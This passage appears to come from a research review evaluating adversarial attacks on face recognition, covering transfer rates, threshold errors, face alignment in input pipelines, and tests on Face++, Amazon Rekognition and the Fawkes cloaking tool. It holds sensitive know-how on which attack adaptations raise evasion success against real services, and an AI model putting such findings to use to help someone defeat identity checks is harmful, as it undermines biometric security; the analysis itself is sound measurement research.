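A more recent experiment suggests that the choice of test photographs can matter more than any of the factors above. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) ran one standard attack on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which both *FACESEC* and *RobFR* used, and on FairFace, which is more ethnically balanced. The attacker aimed only to break the match, not to impersonate a particular person. With white-box access and the larger of two limits on how much a photograph could be changed, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of photographs in both collections. When they transferred it to another recogniser, it succeeded on 87.6% of the LFW photographs but only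 5.3% of the FairFace ones.

With the smaller limit, white-box attacks succeeded much more often on FairFace (89.9%) than on LFW (26.4%), but transfer attacks succeeded less often on FairFace (1.0%) than on LFW (6.3%). A high white-box success rate evidently doesn't indicate how well the same attack transfers.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. More than 75% of the faces in LFW, and in a widely used public training collection, are Caucasian, while more than 75% of those in FairFace are not. Recognisers trained mostly on one group may process faces from that group in similar ways but differ more on other faces, so a change designed to fool one recogniser would work poorly against another on those other faces. This is plausible, but the two collections may also differ in picture quality or pose, and the experiment did not separate these causes. Either way, a transfer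 rate measured only on LFW may be far too high for much of the world's population.

### Queries to the target

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate that resembles it. In 2019, Dong and colleagues published a decision-based attack on face recognition, which uses only the system's yes-or-no answers. The attack is an evolutionary search that tries random variations of an image and keeps the useful ones. Kim and colleagues call the number of queries it needs "huge". The queries are also adaptive, since each depends on the answer to the last, and Kim and colleagues point out that defenders have methods for detecting such sequences.

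An attacker needs far fewer queries if the system returns scores. Kim and colleagues compared transfer with score access on the same target, a modern recogniser that differed from the surrogate in its type of network, loss function and training data. Their attack, a form of impersonation, generated a new face of a chosen sex or ethnic group that the recogniser accepted as a photograph of someone outside that group. For each person, the attacker submitted a fixed set of 100 generated faces at once and used the scores from comparing them with that person's photograph.

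Querying the target for scores helped most where attacks transferred poorly from the surrogate. On LFW, scores helped only a little. Depending on the chosen group, success was between 68% and 99% by transfer and between 74% and nearly 100% with scores. On FairFace, scores raised success from 38–67% by transfer to 79–99%.

The figure of 100 comparisons excludes a preparatory step, in which the attacker uses the target system to compare the 100 generated faces with one another. This step takes up to 10,000 comparisons. The attacker needs to do it only once per target system, so it adds few queries per person in an attack on thousands of people, but it accounts for nearly all the queries in an attack on a single photograph.

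### Why impersonation results do not measure evasion

Many papers on transfer report only impersonation, but an altered photograph can match the impersonated person while still matching the person it shows. In the earlier example, the two people's stored embeddings are at right angles and the threshold is 0.467. If the photograph's embedding moves straight from the original person's stored embedding towards the impersonated person's, it begins to match the impersonated person after 28 degrees but keeps matching the original person until 62 degrees.

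A white-box attacker can see this and keep altering the image. A transfer attack keeps only part of its effect, so the altered face may well match the impersonated person while still matching the original one, which counts as a successful impersonation and a failed evasion.

A lower threshold makes the middle zone wider. Ten of the 15 recognisers in *RobFR* had thresholds equivalent to a cosine similarity below 0.3. With the strongest white-box attack, impersonation took a smaller change than evasion on every recogniser except FaceNet, which had one of the highest thresholds.

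*FACESEC* seems to show the reverse. When attackers had full knowledge of the system, faint changes achieved evasion 98% of the time and impersonation 97% of the time. With no knowledge, evasion still succeeded 76% of the time, but impersonation fell to 16%. The tested systems were closed-set and had no threshold, unlike those most evaders face. Closed-set systems give each photograph exactly one name, so an attack that produces the chosen wrong name also removes the right one. This means there is no middle zone, and evasion can never be harder than impersonation.

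An impersonation rate therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the evasion rate. If 60% of altered photographs achieve impersonation by transfer, the evasion rate for the same photographs could be 90% or 30%. To measure evasion, researchers would have to compare each altered photograph with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person, at the same threshold.

### A competition with a surrogate outside the test

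Researchers who choose both the surrogate and the target may choose pairs that are unusually alike. The *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, held for the International Joint Conference on Biometrics and described by Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), split these roles. The organisers made the attacks on a public ArcFace model, which they did not evaluate, and competing teams supplied the targets. In one track, teams trained recognisers to keep working on attacked images, and in another they built detectors for such images.

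The private test set held 11,000 pairs of good-quality photographs, similar to those in visa applications, with each pair showing the same person. The organisers used four methods to produce 44,000 evasion attacks and two to produce 220,000 impersonation attacks. Because they tested evasion and impersonation separately, the results for one do not have to be inferred from the other.

Two of the four evasion methods require no surrogate model. One draws a grid of black lines over the face, and the other corrupts the pixel values directly. The other two fit a change to the ArcFace model, using techniques meant to help the change work on other models. An overall evasion rate would combine both kinds of method, but comparing them could show how much of the success comes from fitting the change to a model and how much from damaging the picture. Few transfer experiments include such a comparison,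 although the strong form of the claim depends on it.

The targets were unusual, however. The teams could train only on the data that Tremoço and colleagues supplied, which included images attacked by ten methods using the same ArcFace model, and one of those methods appeared again in the final test. The defenders therefore knew a good deal about the attacker, while an ordinary operator would know nothing about the surrogate an evader has chosen. Attacks probably succeed less often against these targets than against equally good recognisers whose developers had not prepared for them.

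### How unknown the targets were

In most of these experiments, the "unknown" target had a lot in common with the surrogate. When *FACESEC* withheld the training data, the attacker used different photographs of the same 100 people. The three ArcFace recognisers also started from the same large face collection and loss function, so an attacker who knew nothing about one of them still had the other two among the surrogates.

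VGGFace is the only one of the five networks without residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers. When the attacker knew nothing about the target, faint changes succeeded against VGGFace 40% of the time, compared with 81% to 87% for the other four. One network is weak evidence, but a target with a truly different design might resist transferred attacks about as well as VGGFace did, or better.

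*RobFR* has a wider range of designs but a similar weakness. Nine of its 15 recognisers use mathematically equivalent loss functions, and five share one network design. The newer recognisers that Kim and colleagues tested are less alike, and again the target more similar to the surrogate was easier to attack. On FairFace, their generated faces transferred at rates of 67% to 84% to a target that shared the surrogate's loss function and broad type of network, compared with the 38% to 67% given above for the target that shared neither.

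The high transfer rates are still relevant in practice, because many operators license a recogniser or adapt a public one, and their systems may also be closely related to an attacker's surrogate. The rates between public recognisers are probably a fair guide to such systems, but probably overestimate how often attacks transfer to a recogniser that a company developed independently on its own data. An attacker usually can't tell which kind of system they face.

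The experiments also gave the attacker the target system's face detection and alignment. In *RobFR*, one detector located and aligned every face, and the attacks started from the resulting crops of 112 by 112 pixels. A deployed system would have to find and align the face again in the altered photograph, but the recognisers in *RobFR* only resized the crop where necessary.

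## Re-scoring lab attacks through a realistic input pipeline

In laboratory tests like these, the attacker doesn't have to guess how the target system prepares images for recognition. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured how much of the reported success depends on this. They took photographs that several attacks had already altered, passed them through the detection, alignment and cropping steps of a typical deployed system, and counted the evasions again.

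### What published tests feed to the recogniser

They began by surveying thirteen methods, published between 2021 and 2026, for altering portraits so that face recognition fails on them. For ten, they read the code that produced the reported success rates. For two, they had only the attack code, and for one, only the paper.

Seven of the thirteen methods shrink the whole photograph, background included, to the recogniser's input size. Four crop the photograph to a face detector's box, and one doesn't document this step. One project scores evasion on whole photographs and impersonation on detector crops. Only TIP-IM both detects and aligns the face. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (2020) introduced it to simulate realistic identification systems on social media. Parlayıcı and colleagues know of no deployed system that skips alignment.

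Published figures can differ a lot even when the stated conditions are the same. Two of the surveyed papers tested the same third-party method on the same photographs at the same nominal thresholds, but their impersonation rates for it differed by an average of 15.3 percentage points across four recognisers, and by 23.7 points on one of them. Neither paper documents the choice that caused the difference. One of the two, *DiffAM* (2024), claims a gain of 12.98% over its rivals, which is smaller than the average difference between the two papers' results for one of those rivals.

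### The same files, scored twice

The main test used 1,000 portraits and four recognisers from 2016 to 2019. The researchers fitted each attack to three of the recognisers and tested it on the fourth, taking each as the target in turn. An attack succeeded if the altered photograph's similarity to the original fell below the threshold, or if the detector found no face. The researchers set a separate threshold for each front end, at a false accept rate of 1%.

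The first attack, MI-FGSM, is a standard transfer method from 2018 that refines a change in small steps. Here it could alter every pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. The second is the researchers' own earlier method, which sets how much each pixel may change and concentrates the change on the face. The researchers then scored the same files on three newer recognisers that neither attack had used as a surrogate.

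| Attack | Recognisers | Whole photograph | Aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | four older | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Allocation attack | four older | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MI-FGSM | three newer | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Allocation attack | three newer | 75.5% | 35.1% |

The standard attack's success rate fell by more than half on the older recognisers, and from two in five to almost zero on the newer ones.

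The loss in the first row is probably too high, because FaceNet, one of the surrogates, received images in the wrong numerical format while the attack was being fitted. When the researchers repeated the attack with the correct format on 300 photographs, the realistic pipeline reduced its success from 60.2% to 38.3%, a loss of 36% instead of 56%. On the newer recognisers, the corrected attack still lost 71% to 93% of its success.

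A real gallery normally holds other pictures of the person, so the researchers also ran a test on 142 people, using up to nine other photographs of each and counting an evasion only if none of them matched. MI-FGSM's evasion rate fell from 92.1% to 64.6% in this test, compared with a fall from 74.7% to 37.2% for the same people when each attacked photograph was compared with its own original, as usual. Both rates are higher in the new test because two different photographs of a person are less alike to begin with than two copies of one photograph. Some of the extra evasions may be misses that would have happened without an attack.

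In *FACESEC*, faint changes of 8 grey levels evaded unknown recognisers 76% of the time. At the same limit, MI-FGSM evaded the four older recognisers only 3.2% of the time here, even on whole photographs. Two likely reasons for the difference are the starting similarity of 1 and the fact that the *FACESEC* figure comes from closed-set systems.

### Why the change stops working

Resampling caused much more of the loss than cropping, which discards the part of the perturbation outside the face. When the researchers added the steps of the realistic front end one at a time, MI-FGSM lost 4.7 points from cropping, 1.5 from rotating the face upright, and 26.6 from resampling.

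Resampling calculates the recogniser's 112 by 112 pixel input from a larger picture. Shrinking a whole photograph 256 pixels wide to that size takes one sample about every 2.3 pixels. The aligned crop covers only about 199 of those 256 pixels, so the samples are about 1.8 pixels apart and the face is 1.28 times larger in the input. The recogniser therefore receives the perturbation at a different size and in different positions from those the attacker fitted it for.

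The positions can matter a great deal. Suppose, as a simplified case, that an attack raises the first pixel in a row by 16 grey levels, lowers the second by 16, raises the third, and so on. Software that reads every second pixel, starting with the first, finds only increases. If it starts with the second, it finds only decreases, the opposite of what the attacker intended. If the attack instead raised ten neighbouring pixels and lowered the next ten, the starting point would hardly matter.

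MI-FGSM produces mostly fine patterns of the first kind. When the researchers moved the sampling positions by half an output pixel and changed nothing else, its success rate on one recogniser fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The allocation attack produces coarser patterns, and the same shift lowered its success rate by at most 3.5 percentage points on any recogniser. It was more sensitive to face size. On the same recogniser, its success rate was 95.3% at the expected size and 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times larger.

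Some of the apparent transfer between recognisers therefore comes only from a shared sampling grid. FaceNet takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, while the other three older recognisers take 112 by 112. With the realistic front end, MI-FGSM lost only 2.7 points against FaceNet, compared with 26.0 to 53.4 points against the others. In a further test, the researchers forced FaceNet onto the others' grid, and the loss rose from 9.5 to 28.5 points. The transfer tests in *RobFR*, which mostly involved no resampling, may have the same problem, and this may help explain why attacks fitted to FaceNet transferred worst there.

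### Thresholds copied from paper to paper

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each of the older recognisers. The earliest copy that Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is from July 2021, and the code of seven later methods contains the same numbers to six decimal places. No paper explains how they were calculated.

The thresholds are supposed to give a false accept rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of pairs of different people are wrongly accepted as the same person. The measured rate was 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. Whole photographs gave higher rates because photographs of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike. When the researchers repeated the check on 500 celebrities whose identities were known, the rates were 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on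 whole photographs.

A threshold that is too low makes evasion look less successful than it is and impersonation more successful. For MobileFace, the recogniser with the largest error, the copied threshold is 0.302, but a false accept rate of 1% on whole photographs requires 0.402. At the copied threshold, an altered photograph that scores 0.35 against the person it shows would be wrongly counted as a failed evasion, and one that scores 0.35 against somebody else would be wrongly counted as a successful impersonation.

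The copied thresholds therefore make published evasion rates on whole photographs too low, while the missing alignment usually makes them too high, so the two errors partly offset each other. With the copied thresholds, the realistic front end would have appeared to lower MI-FGSM's evasion rate by 19.3 points instead of 30.5. For impersonation, correcting the thresholds roughly halved the success rates of two published methods in the researchers' own reruns, from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. The second method, *DiffAM*, has a published rate of 75.8%, and the researchers could explain only a small part of the difference.

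Thresholds do not carry over between collections of photographs. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), a single threshold for one recogniser gave false accept rates of 0.167%, 0.767% and 0.171% on three standard benchmarks. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) warns that thresholds estimated on such benchmarks may inflate impersonation rates. Thresholds that are too low would also make evasion look harder than it is.

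### A measure in which the thresholds cancel

Anyone who distrusts the recalculated thresholds could also distrust the drop from 54.8% to 24.4%. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore compared the similarity scores directly. For each altered photograph they took its cosine similarity to the unaltered version under both front ends and subtracted:

shift = cosine (whole photograph) − cosine (aligned crop)

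A negative shift means that a system that aligns faces rates the altered photograph as more similar to its subject than the usual test does, so the usual test overstates how well the attack works.

Take three invented photographs and the actual thresholds for FaceNet, 0.483 on whole photographs and 0.467 on aligned crops.

| Photograph | Score, whole | Score, aligned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
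| A | 0.30 | 0.41 | evades both |
| B | 0.42 | 0.53 | evades only on the whole photograph |
| C | 0.60 | 0.71 | evades neither |

Every photograph shifts by −0.11, but only B changes the success rate. A collection of photographs like A and C would show no drop in success rate, even though the attack had weakened equally on all of them.

Photograph B shows how the thresholds cancel out. The margin, which is the threshold minus the score, is 0.483 − 0.42 = 0.063 on the whole photograph and 0.467 − 0.53 = −0.063 on the aligned crop. The score therefore goes from below the threshold to above it, and the margin changes by −0.126. Of that change, 0.467 − 0.483 = −0.016 comes from the difference between the thresholds and would appear even if nobody had altered the photograph. Removing it leaves 0.42 − 0.53 = −0.110, the difference between the two scores, which does not depend on the thresholds.

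The loss in success rate varies much more with attack strength than the average shift does. With changes of 8 grey levels, the realistic front end lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by only 2.7 points, because the attack rarely succeeded even without it. The loss was 22.2 points at 16 levels but only 5.2 at 32, because the attack was then strong enough to succeed anyway. Over the same range, the average shift stayed between −0.028 and −0.037. So the percentage of success that an attack loses to alignment depends mostly on how much change the researchers allowed, and a figure such as 56% applies only to the strength at which they measured it.

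In the main test, the average shift for MI-FGSM was −0.109 on the older recognisers and −0.239 on the newer ones. For the allocation attack it was −0.013 and −0.142, and the researchers describe the second shift as 10.7 times larger than the first. That ratio means little because one of the four older recognisers, MobileFace, shifted by 0.136 in the opposite direction and cancelled most of the effect on the other three, which averaged −0.063. When the detector runs on the altered photograph, as it would in practice, the supplement's average for all four is slightly positive. The allocation attack does weaken more on the newer recognisers, but the ratio is closer to two than to ten.

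### An attack that the usual test understated

If the problem is a mismatch between front ends, an attack fitted to aligned crops should do badly on whole photographs and better in a realistic system. Parlayıcı and colleagues recorded this prediction before testing it with TIP-IM, which fits its change to the aligned face and then pastes the result back into the photograph.

TIP-IM succeeded 17.8% of the time on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned crops, and it did better on aligned crops against each of the four recognisers. In a comparison with MI-FGSM and two of its variants, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points in the usual test. On aligned crops it came third, ahead of MI-FGSM, although its changes were limited to 12 grey levels and the others' to 16. When the researchers raised its limit to 16, its average shift was +0.184, compared with −0.046 for MI-FGSM.

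A realistic front end therefore favours attacks fitted to it and doesn't weaken every attack. The researchers changed several of TIP-IM's original settings, so the 42.9% is not comparable with the rates its developers reported, but none of those changes explains the direction of the effect.

### What knowledge of the front end is worth

Parlayıcı and colleagues then fitted the attacks to aligned crops as well as whole photographs, without otherwise changing the attack methods or giving the attacker more information about the target's recogniser. On aligned crops, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 24.4% to 74.6% against the older recognisers and from 1.9% to 47.3% against the newer ones. The allocation attack's success rate rose from 86.0% to 98.2% against the older recognisers and from 35.1% to 83.9% against the newer ones.

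Part of the gain requires no knowledge of alignment. Making the allocation attack tolerate faces of different sizes raised its success on the older recognisers from 86.0% to 92.2%, and using the actual alignment added the other half of the gain. This is the researchers' main evidence on how much knowing the alignment contributes, but it may understate that contribution because the attack's success rate was already close to 100%.

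MI-FGSM seems to show a similar split on the newer recognisers. Averaged over the three recognisers, the success rate on aligned crops was 8% for the corrected version, 26% for a variant that randomly rescales the image, and 48% for the version fitted to alignment. These figures come from separate runs with some differences in preparation, so the comparison is rough.

Another experiment compared two gaps in the attacker's knowledge. The target was a newer recogniser behind a front end that aligns faces. The attacker either accounted for alignment or did not, and used either four older surrogates or those four plus a newer recogniser other than the target. The table gives the success rate of MI-FGSM on 300 photographs.

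| Attack fitted to | Older surrogates | One newer surrogate added |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs only | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| Whole photographs and aligned crops | 60.3% | 86.0% |

Accounting for alignment helped far more than adding a newer surrogate, and with both changes an attack that had almost always failed succeeded in most cases. In *FACESEC*, knowing the recogniser's design helped attackers most, but those tests did not vary the front end.

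An attacker who is sure that the target aligns faces can do better still by fitting the attack to aligned crops alone. With the older surrogates, this raised the success rate by 15 points, from 60.3% to 75.3%. If the target actually used whole photographs, it lowered the success rate by 19 points, from 70.7% to 51.7%.

An attacker needs to know that the target aligns faces in roughly the standard way, which is common knowledge in the field, but doesn't need the details of a particular installation. The adapted attack kept at least 87% of its gain on front ends with other output sizes and a wider crop, and 72% to 78% on plain detector crops. It also worked when a public face recognition library did all the detection, alignment and embedding with its own code. These results matter more for the strong form of the claim than the original drop from 54.8% to 24.4%, because they show that much of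 the drop came from testing attacks that ignored public information.

### Face++ and Amazon Rekognition

The researchers also submitted about 100 altered photographs to each of two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition. They could not inspect either service's internals and had not used either one to fit the attacks. The laboratory columns below show results for the same photographs on one older recogniser, which the researchers had not used as a surrogate.

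| Attack | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, aligned crop | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| MI-FGSM, adapted | 76% | 65% | 57% | 54% |
| Allocation attack | 100% | 72% | 62% | 18% |
| Allocation attack, adapted | 99% | 99% | 89% | 74% |

On Face++, the aligned laboratory test was off from the actual result by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 32 for the usual test. The aligned test was also more accurate on Rekognition, but it was still off by 24 points. For the unadapted allocation attack, it gave 72% when the actual result was 18%. Alignment explains only part of the gap between the laboratory and Rekognition results, and differences between the recognisers presumably explain much of the rest.

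The Rekognition column uses a threshold of 80 out of 100, the value Amazon documents for a match. None of 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10, so every threshold from 10 to 90 is consistent with a false accept rate of 1% or less. Across those thresholds, the adapted allocation attack's success rate ranges from 21% to 78%. For Face++, the researchers estimated the threshold for a 1% false accept rate from 300 pairs, so about three pairs determined it.

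The samples are small, so the percentages could easily be off by 10 points. But the adapted attacks defeated both services in more than half of the attempts at these thresholds, without any queries to guide them. This result is direct evidence against the strong form, at least for digital photographs.

### Seven detectors and a known recogniser

An earlier study, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), isolated a different part of the front end, the face detector. Croft, Du and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the recogniser, an ArcFace model, and withheld only the detector. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three attacks (LowKey, TIP-IM and the method behind MI-FGSM), fitting each attack to the crops from one of seven detectors. They then scored the altered photographs with all seven, at a false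 accept rate of 5%.

When the attacker and the system used the same detector, at least 99% of the attacks succeeded. With different detectors, success fell as low as 22%, for LowKey fitted to the crops of either of two detectors and tested on a system using a third, OpenCV's. This is the "up to 78%" in the paper's abstract. Most combinations did much better, and among three detectors that crop faces in similar ways, success stayed at 98% or more. The direction of the mismatch also mattered, since attacks fitted to OpenCV's crops succeeded at least 90% of the time whichever detector the system used.

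Since the attacker already had the recogniser's weights, the detector alone caused these failures. An attacker with white-box access to the recogniser can therefore still fail if they have to guess how the system crops the face. As in the later study, part of the remedy was to allow for more than one possibility. When Croft and colleagues fitted LowKey to the crops of several detectors, its success in one of the harder combinations rose from 66% to 90%.

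Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the detector hardly mattered. Replacing one detector with another changed MI-FGSM's success from 24.4% to 25.2% and the allocation attack's from 86.0% to 84.5%. The two studies differ because Croft and colleagues left alignment out. Their systems cropped the box each detector drew, and these boxes vary in size and position. Alignment removes most of this variation by putting the face in the same standard position whichever detector found it. The detector is therefore an important unknown only when a system crops by box without aligning. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests, a front end that only crops the box reduced MI-FGSM's success about as much as alignment did, and considerably more on one recogniser.

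The studies also disagree about what happens when the perturbation itself misleads the detector. Croft and colleagues reused the crop from the unaltered photograph in their main tests. When they ran the detector again on photographs altered by LowKey, the crop moved slightly and the average similarity to the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30, which is a weaker attack but still far from a match. They had fitted the perturbation to one exact crop, so any movement spoiled the fit. In the later study, the displaced landmarks helped the attacker by 2 to 4 points. Its attacks had been fitted to the whole photograph, so moving the crop did not spoil the fit, and the misplaced crop made recognition harder.

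Both studies suggest that the formula for blending neighbouring pixels during resizing matters little if the software samples the same region at the same scale. Croft and colleagues found almost no difference between the four formulas they compared, except that one attack barely worked when they fitted it with the crudest formula. They do not explain this exception.

### How much weight the figures can bear

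*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* is a preprint, and its researchers have an interest in some of the results because they developed both the allocation attack and the adaptation that restores its success. They disclose this, and the correction lowers their own attack's score. The strongest evidence for the front-end mismatch comes from MI-FGSM and TIP-IM, which other groups developed. The evidence on how much alignment knowledge contributes depends more on the researchers' own method.

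They reran one experiment on a second set of machines. Individual success rates changed by up to 6.3 points, but every front-end effect stayed in the same direction. A programming error is unlikely to explain these effects, because the library test prepared the images without any of their own code. No other group appears to have replicated the study or published a reply. Croft and colleagues provide partial independent support. They also found that an attack fitted to one front end can fail on another, but they did not test alignment or unknown recognisers.

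The front-end result applies only to evasion. After the researchers corrected the thresholds, alignment did not measurably weaken one of the two published impersonation methods, and the other did slightly better with alignment.

All the photographs were digital files, mostly sharp portraits, and the attacker controlled every pixel until the file reached the system. The study compared each altered photograph with at most nine pictures of one person and did not search a gallery of many people. Its results apply much better to someone who uploads an altered picture than to someone who walks past a camera.

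## Tests on commercial face recognition services

Parlayıcı and colleagues checked their laboratory results on Face++ and Amazon Rekognition, two commercial services that process face images over the internet. A customer uploads photographs, and the supplier runs its own front end and recogniser on them and returns a similarity score or a list of matching people. Customers never see the recogniser's weights or training data, but anyone with an account can test an attack on it. These services are therefore an easy way to find out whether transfer attacks work on proprietary recognisers as well as public ones.

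In a typical test, researchers use surrogate models to design a change to a photograph, send the altered photograph to the service, and record whether the service still matches it to the right person. Measuring the result takes a query, but this is still a transfer attack as long as the researchers don't use the answer to improve the photograph. Someone who had never used the service could send the same photograph and get the same result.

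Most of the tests below date from 2018 to 2022. Suppliers have probably replaced their recognisers since then, so the success rates describe the services of that time.

### A transfer attack on four products in 2018

*Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2018) considers systems that an attacker cannot safely query, such as a cash machine that warns the card holder after a failed attempt. The attacker gets no feedback from the target and doesn't know its weights, but knows roughly what kind of network it uses, because suppliers often publish this.

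Few attackers can train a surrogate on as many photographs as a large supplier has. The researchers found that they could partly make up for this by training the surrogate on extra pictures of the person who wanted to evade recognition, which made it behave more like a better-trained recogniser on that person's face. Having these extra pictures therefore reduces how much the attacker needs to know about the target system.

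The researchers tested the attack on three online services, using 10 photographs of each of 10 people. They submitted each altered photograph with its original. The attack evaded recognition 98% of the time on ColorReco, 96% on FaceVisa and 95% on Face++.

Several of the researchers' choices made evasion harder. They used the original photograph as the reference, and they counted an attempt as a failure if the service found no face, although this would also prevent a match. They also set a lower threshold for evasion than for impersonation (0.623 versus 0.691 on Face++), and an altered photograph had to score below it to count as an evasion.

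Other features of the test make the results less certain. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed without queries tend to alter the photographs more. They report each service's threshold but not the corresponding false accept rate. Ten people is also a small sample, because attacks on photographs of the same person probably tend to succeed or fail together.

The fourth target was a non-public product from SenseTime, a large Chinese supplier. The researchers obtained it through a collaboration. SenseTime had trained its recogniser on 20 million photographs, compared with 3 million for each surrogate. In a test on 100 people, evasion succeeded 89% of the time with the extra pictures and 70% without them. Impersonation succeeded 62% of the time with them and 11% without. The quality of the surrogate evidently mattered much more for impersonation, perhaps because an impersonator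 has to match one particular face.

Even without the extra pictures, seven in ten evasion attempts succeeded against a proprietary recogniser trained on far more data than the surrogates were. This is good evidence against the strong form of the claim, at least for digital files.

### The same photographs on four services

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, tested whether one set of altered photographs would mislead services from several suppliers. They used their own models to design faint changes, which they applied to 4,069 photographs from LFW. The standard LFW test has 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 of different people. They submitted each pair to each service once, without aligning or cropping the photographs.

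| Service | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Highest possible evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.5% | 69.3% | 61% |
| Microsoft | 98.1% | 70.9% | 58% |
| Baidu | 97.7% | 72.1% | 56% |
| Face++ | 97.0% | 73.9% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures. Accuracy counts both missed matches and false matches as errors, and the attack aimed to cause both. Amazon's service gave wrong answers for 30.7% of the altered set, or 1,843 pairs. The evasion rate among the 3,000 same-person pairs could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if all the errors were false matches, to 61%, if all were missed matches. The fall in accuracy shows only that the attack affected the service.

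On the same altered pairs, the accuracy of five public recognisers fell to between 50.8% and 71.5%. The commercial services scored 69.3% to 73.9%, only slightly better than the most resistant public recognisers. Secrecy therefore gave the commercial services little protection against this attack.

Combining the four services did not help much either. Their combined accuracy fell from 99.7% to 72.3%, about the same as for a single service. If the services had made different mistakes, the correct answers from some should have made up for the errors of others. They evidently shared many weaknesses, as the theory of transfer predicts for networks trained on similar data.

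In a separate impersonation test on Face++, Zhong and Deng varied the threshold and the surrogates' training data. At a false accept rate of 1 in 100,000, the attack succeeded 56.7% of the time with surrogates trained on about half a million photographs, and 73.7% of the time with surrogates trained on a much larger collection. At a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, which means a lower threshold, the success rates were 83.8% and 88.4%. The larger collection therefore improved the attack more at the higher threshold. Because the test measured impersonation, it provides little evidence about evasion.

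ReFace, a 2022 attack, lowered the share of photographs that Amazon's service identified correctly from 82% to 16.4%.

### Average scores instead of match rates

Some newer papers test commercial services without reporting how often the attack works. In *Flux-Guard*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that edits a portrait according to a written instruction, such as adding glasses, and also makes a recogniser score it as more similar to another person. They tested it on Face++ and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service. They report the average similarity score between the edited portraits and the person to be impersonated for these services, and conclude that the tool is effective in real-world applications.

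An average score doesn't show how many portraits matched. If a service counts any score above 60 as a match, four portraits that score 90, 90, 10 and 10 include two matches and four that score 50 each include none, though both sets average 50. The average also doesn't show the evasion rate, because it measures only impersonation.

*Flux-Guard* does give match rates for four public recognisers, where impersonation succeeded 86.5% of the time on one collection of portraits. The thresholds are supposed to give a false accept rate of 1%, but unaltered portraits already matched the person to be impersonated 10.4% of the time, and 23.1% of the time on MobileFace. For MobileFace, Wang and colleagues use the copied threshold of 0.302 that Parlayıcı and colleagues found to be too low. Chance resemblance may also have contributed to these high rates for unaltered portraits, since the test used only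 four people to impersonate.

### What the researchers choose

In all these tests, the researchers had control that an evader may lack. They controlled every pixel of the image they sent to the service, which an evader can do with a profile picture but not at a border gate. They also chose the reference photographs, whereas a police force or a bank may hold several other pictures of the evader.

The threshold is often the service's default, but a customer may set a different one, and the 2026 tests on Rekognition showed that this choice strongly affects the results. An evader who has read a paper about a service therefore doesn't know the attack's success rate at a business that uses the service with its own settings.

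Finally, the researchers chose when to run the test. A supplier can replace its recogniser at any time without telling customers, and the same photograph may then get a different score. This matters a great deal to someone who wants protection for years, as the case of Fawkes shows, but hardly at all to someone who needs to evade a system once, soon after a successful test.

### Fawkes and the change at Microsoft

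Fawkes is one of the tools that alter the gallery, so users apply it to their photographs before posting them online. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) reported 100% protection against Microsoft's Azure Face, Rekognition and Face++, which they described as global leaders in face recognition.

The test used 82 photographs of one of the researchers. They uploaded 50 to each service as the gallery, then submitted the other 32, unaltered, to test whether the service recognised that person. They compared the ordinary version of the change with a strengthened one. They had fitted the strengthened version to a surrogate trained to resist small perturbations, because changes fitted to such models tend to transfer better. The table shows the share of the 32 photographs that each service failed to recognise.

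| Service | No change to the gallery | Ordinary change | Strengthened change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The ordinary change gave complete protection on one service and none on another, although the photographs were the same. The services may have matched faces differently. Shan and colleagues believed that Azure trained a model on each customer's photographs, the kind of system they had designed Fawkes for, while Rekognition compared similarity scores.

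The strengthened change succeeded on all three, but it was tested on only one person. Even for that person, 32 successes out of 32 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The test did not directly measure the success rate for anyone else.

All 50 photographs in the gallery were altered, which is the best case for the user. In a laboratory test with a public recogniser, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the person's stored photographs were unaltered, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that users are unlikely to control every picture of themselves. The protection rate was also 68% when the system had two people to choose from and over 99% when it had more than six.

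Azure later began to recognise people despite the altered photographs. NDTV quoted Emily Wenger, one of the developers at the University of Chicago, as saying that it "suddenly somehow became robust to cloaked images". According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the developers reported evidence in early 2021 that Microsoft had trained its recogniser to resist Fawkes, and they promptly updated the tool.

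An outsider can't easily tell whether a supplier has responded to a particular tool or installed a better recogniser, and customers might not notice either change. When Zhong and Deng trained a recogniser on attacked photographs, its accuracy on their altered pairs rose from 54.2% to 82.2%, while its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only from 99.8% to 99.6%. This defence reduced accuracy much less than the one in *RobFR*. A Fawkes user could therefore lose much of their protection while the service seemed to work as before.

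### Why an update cannot protect old photographs

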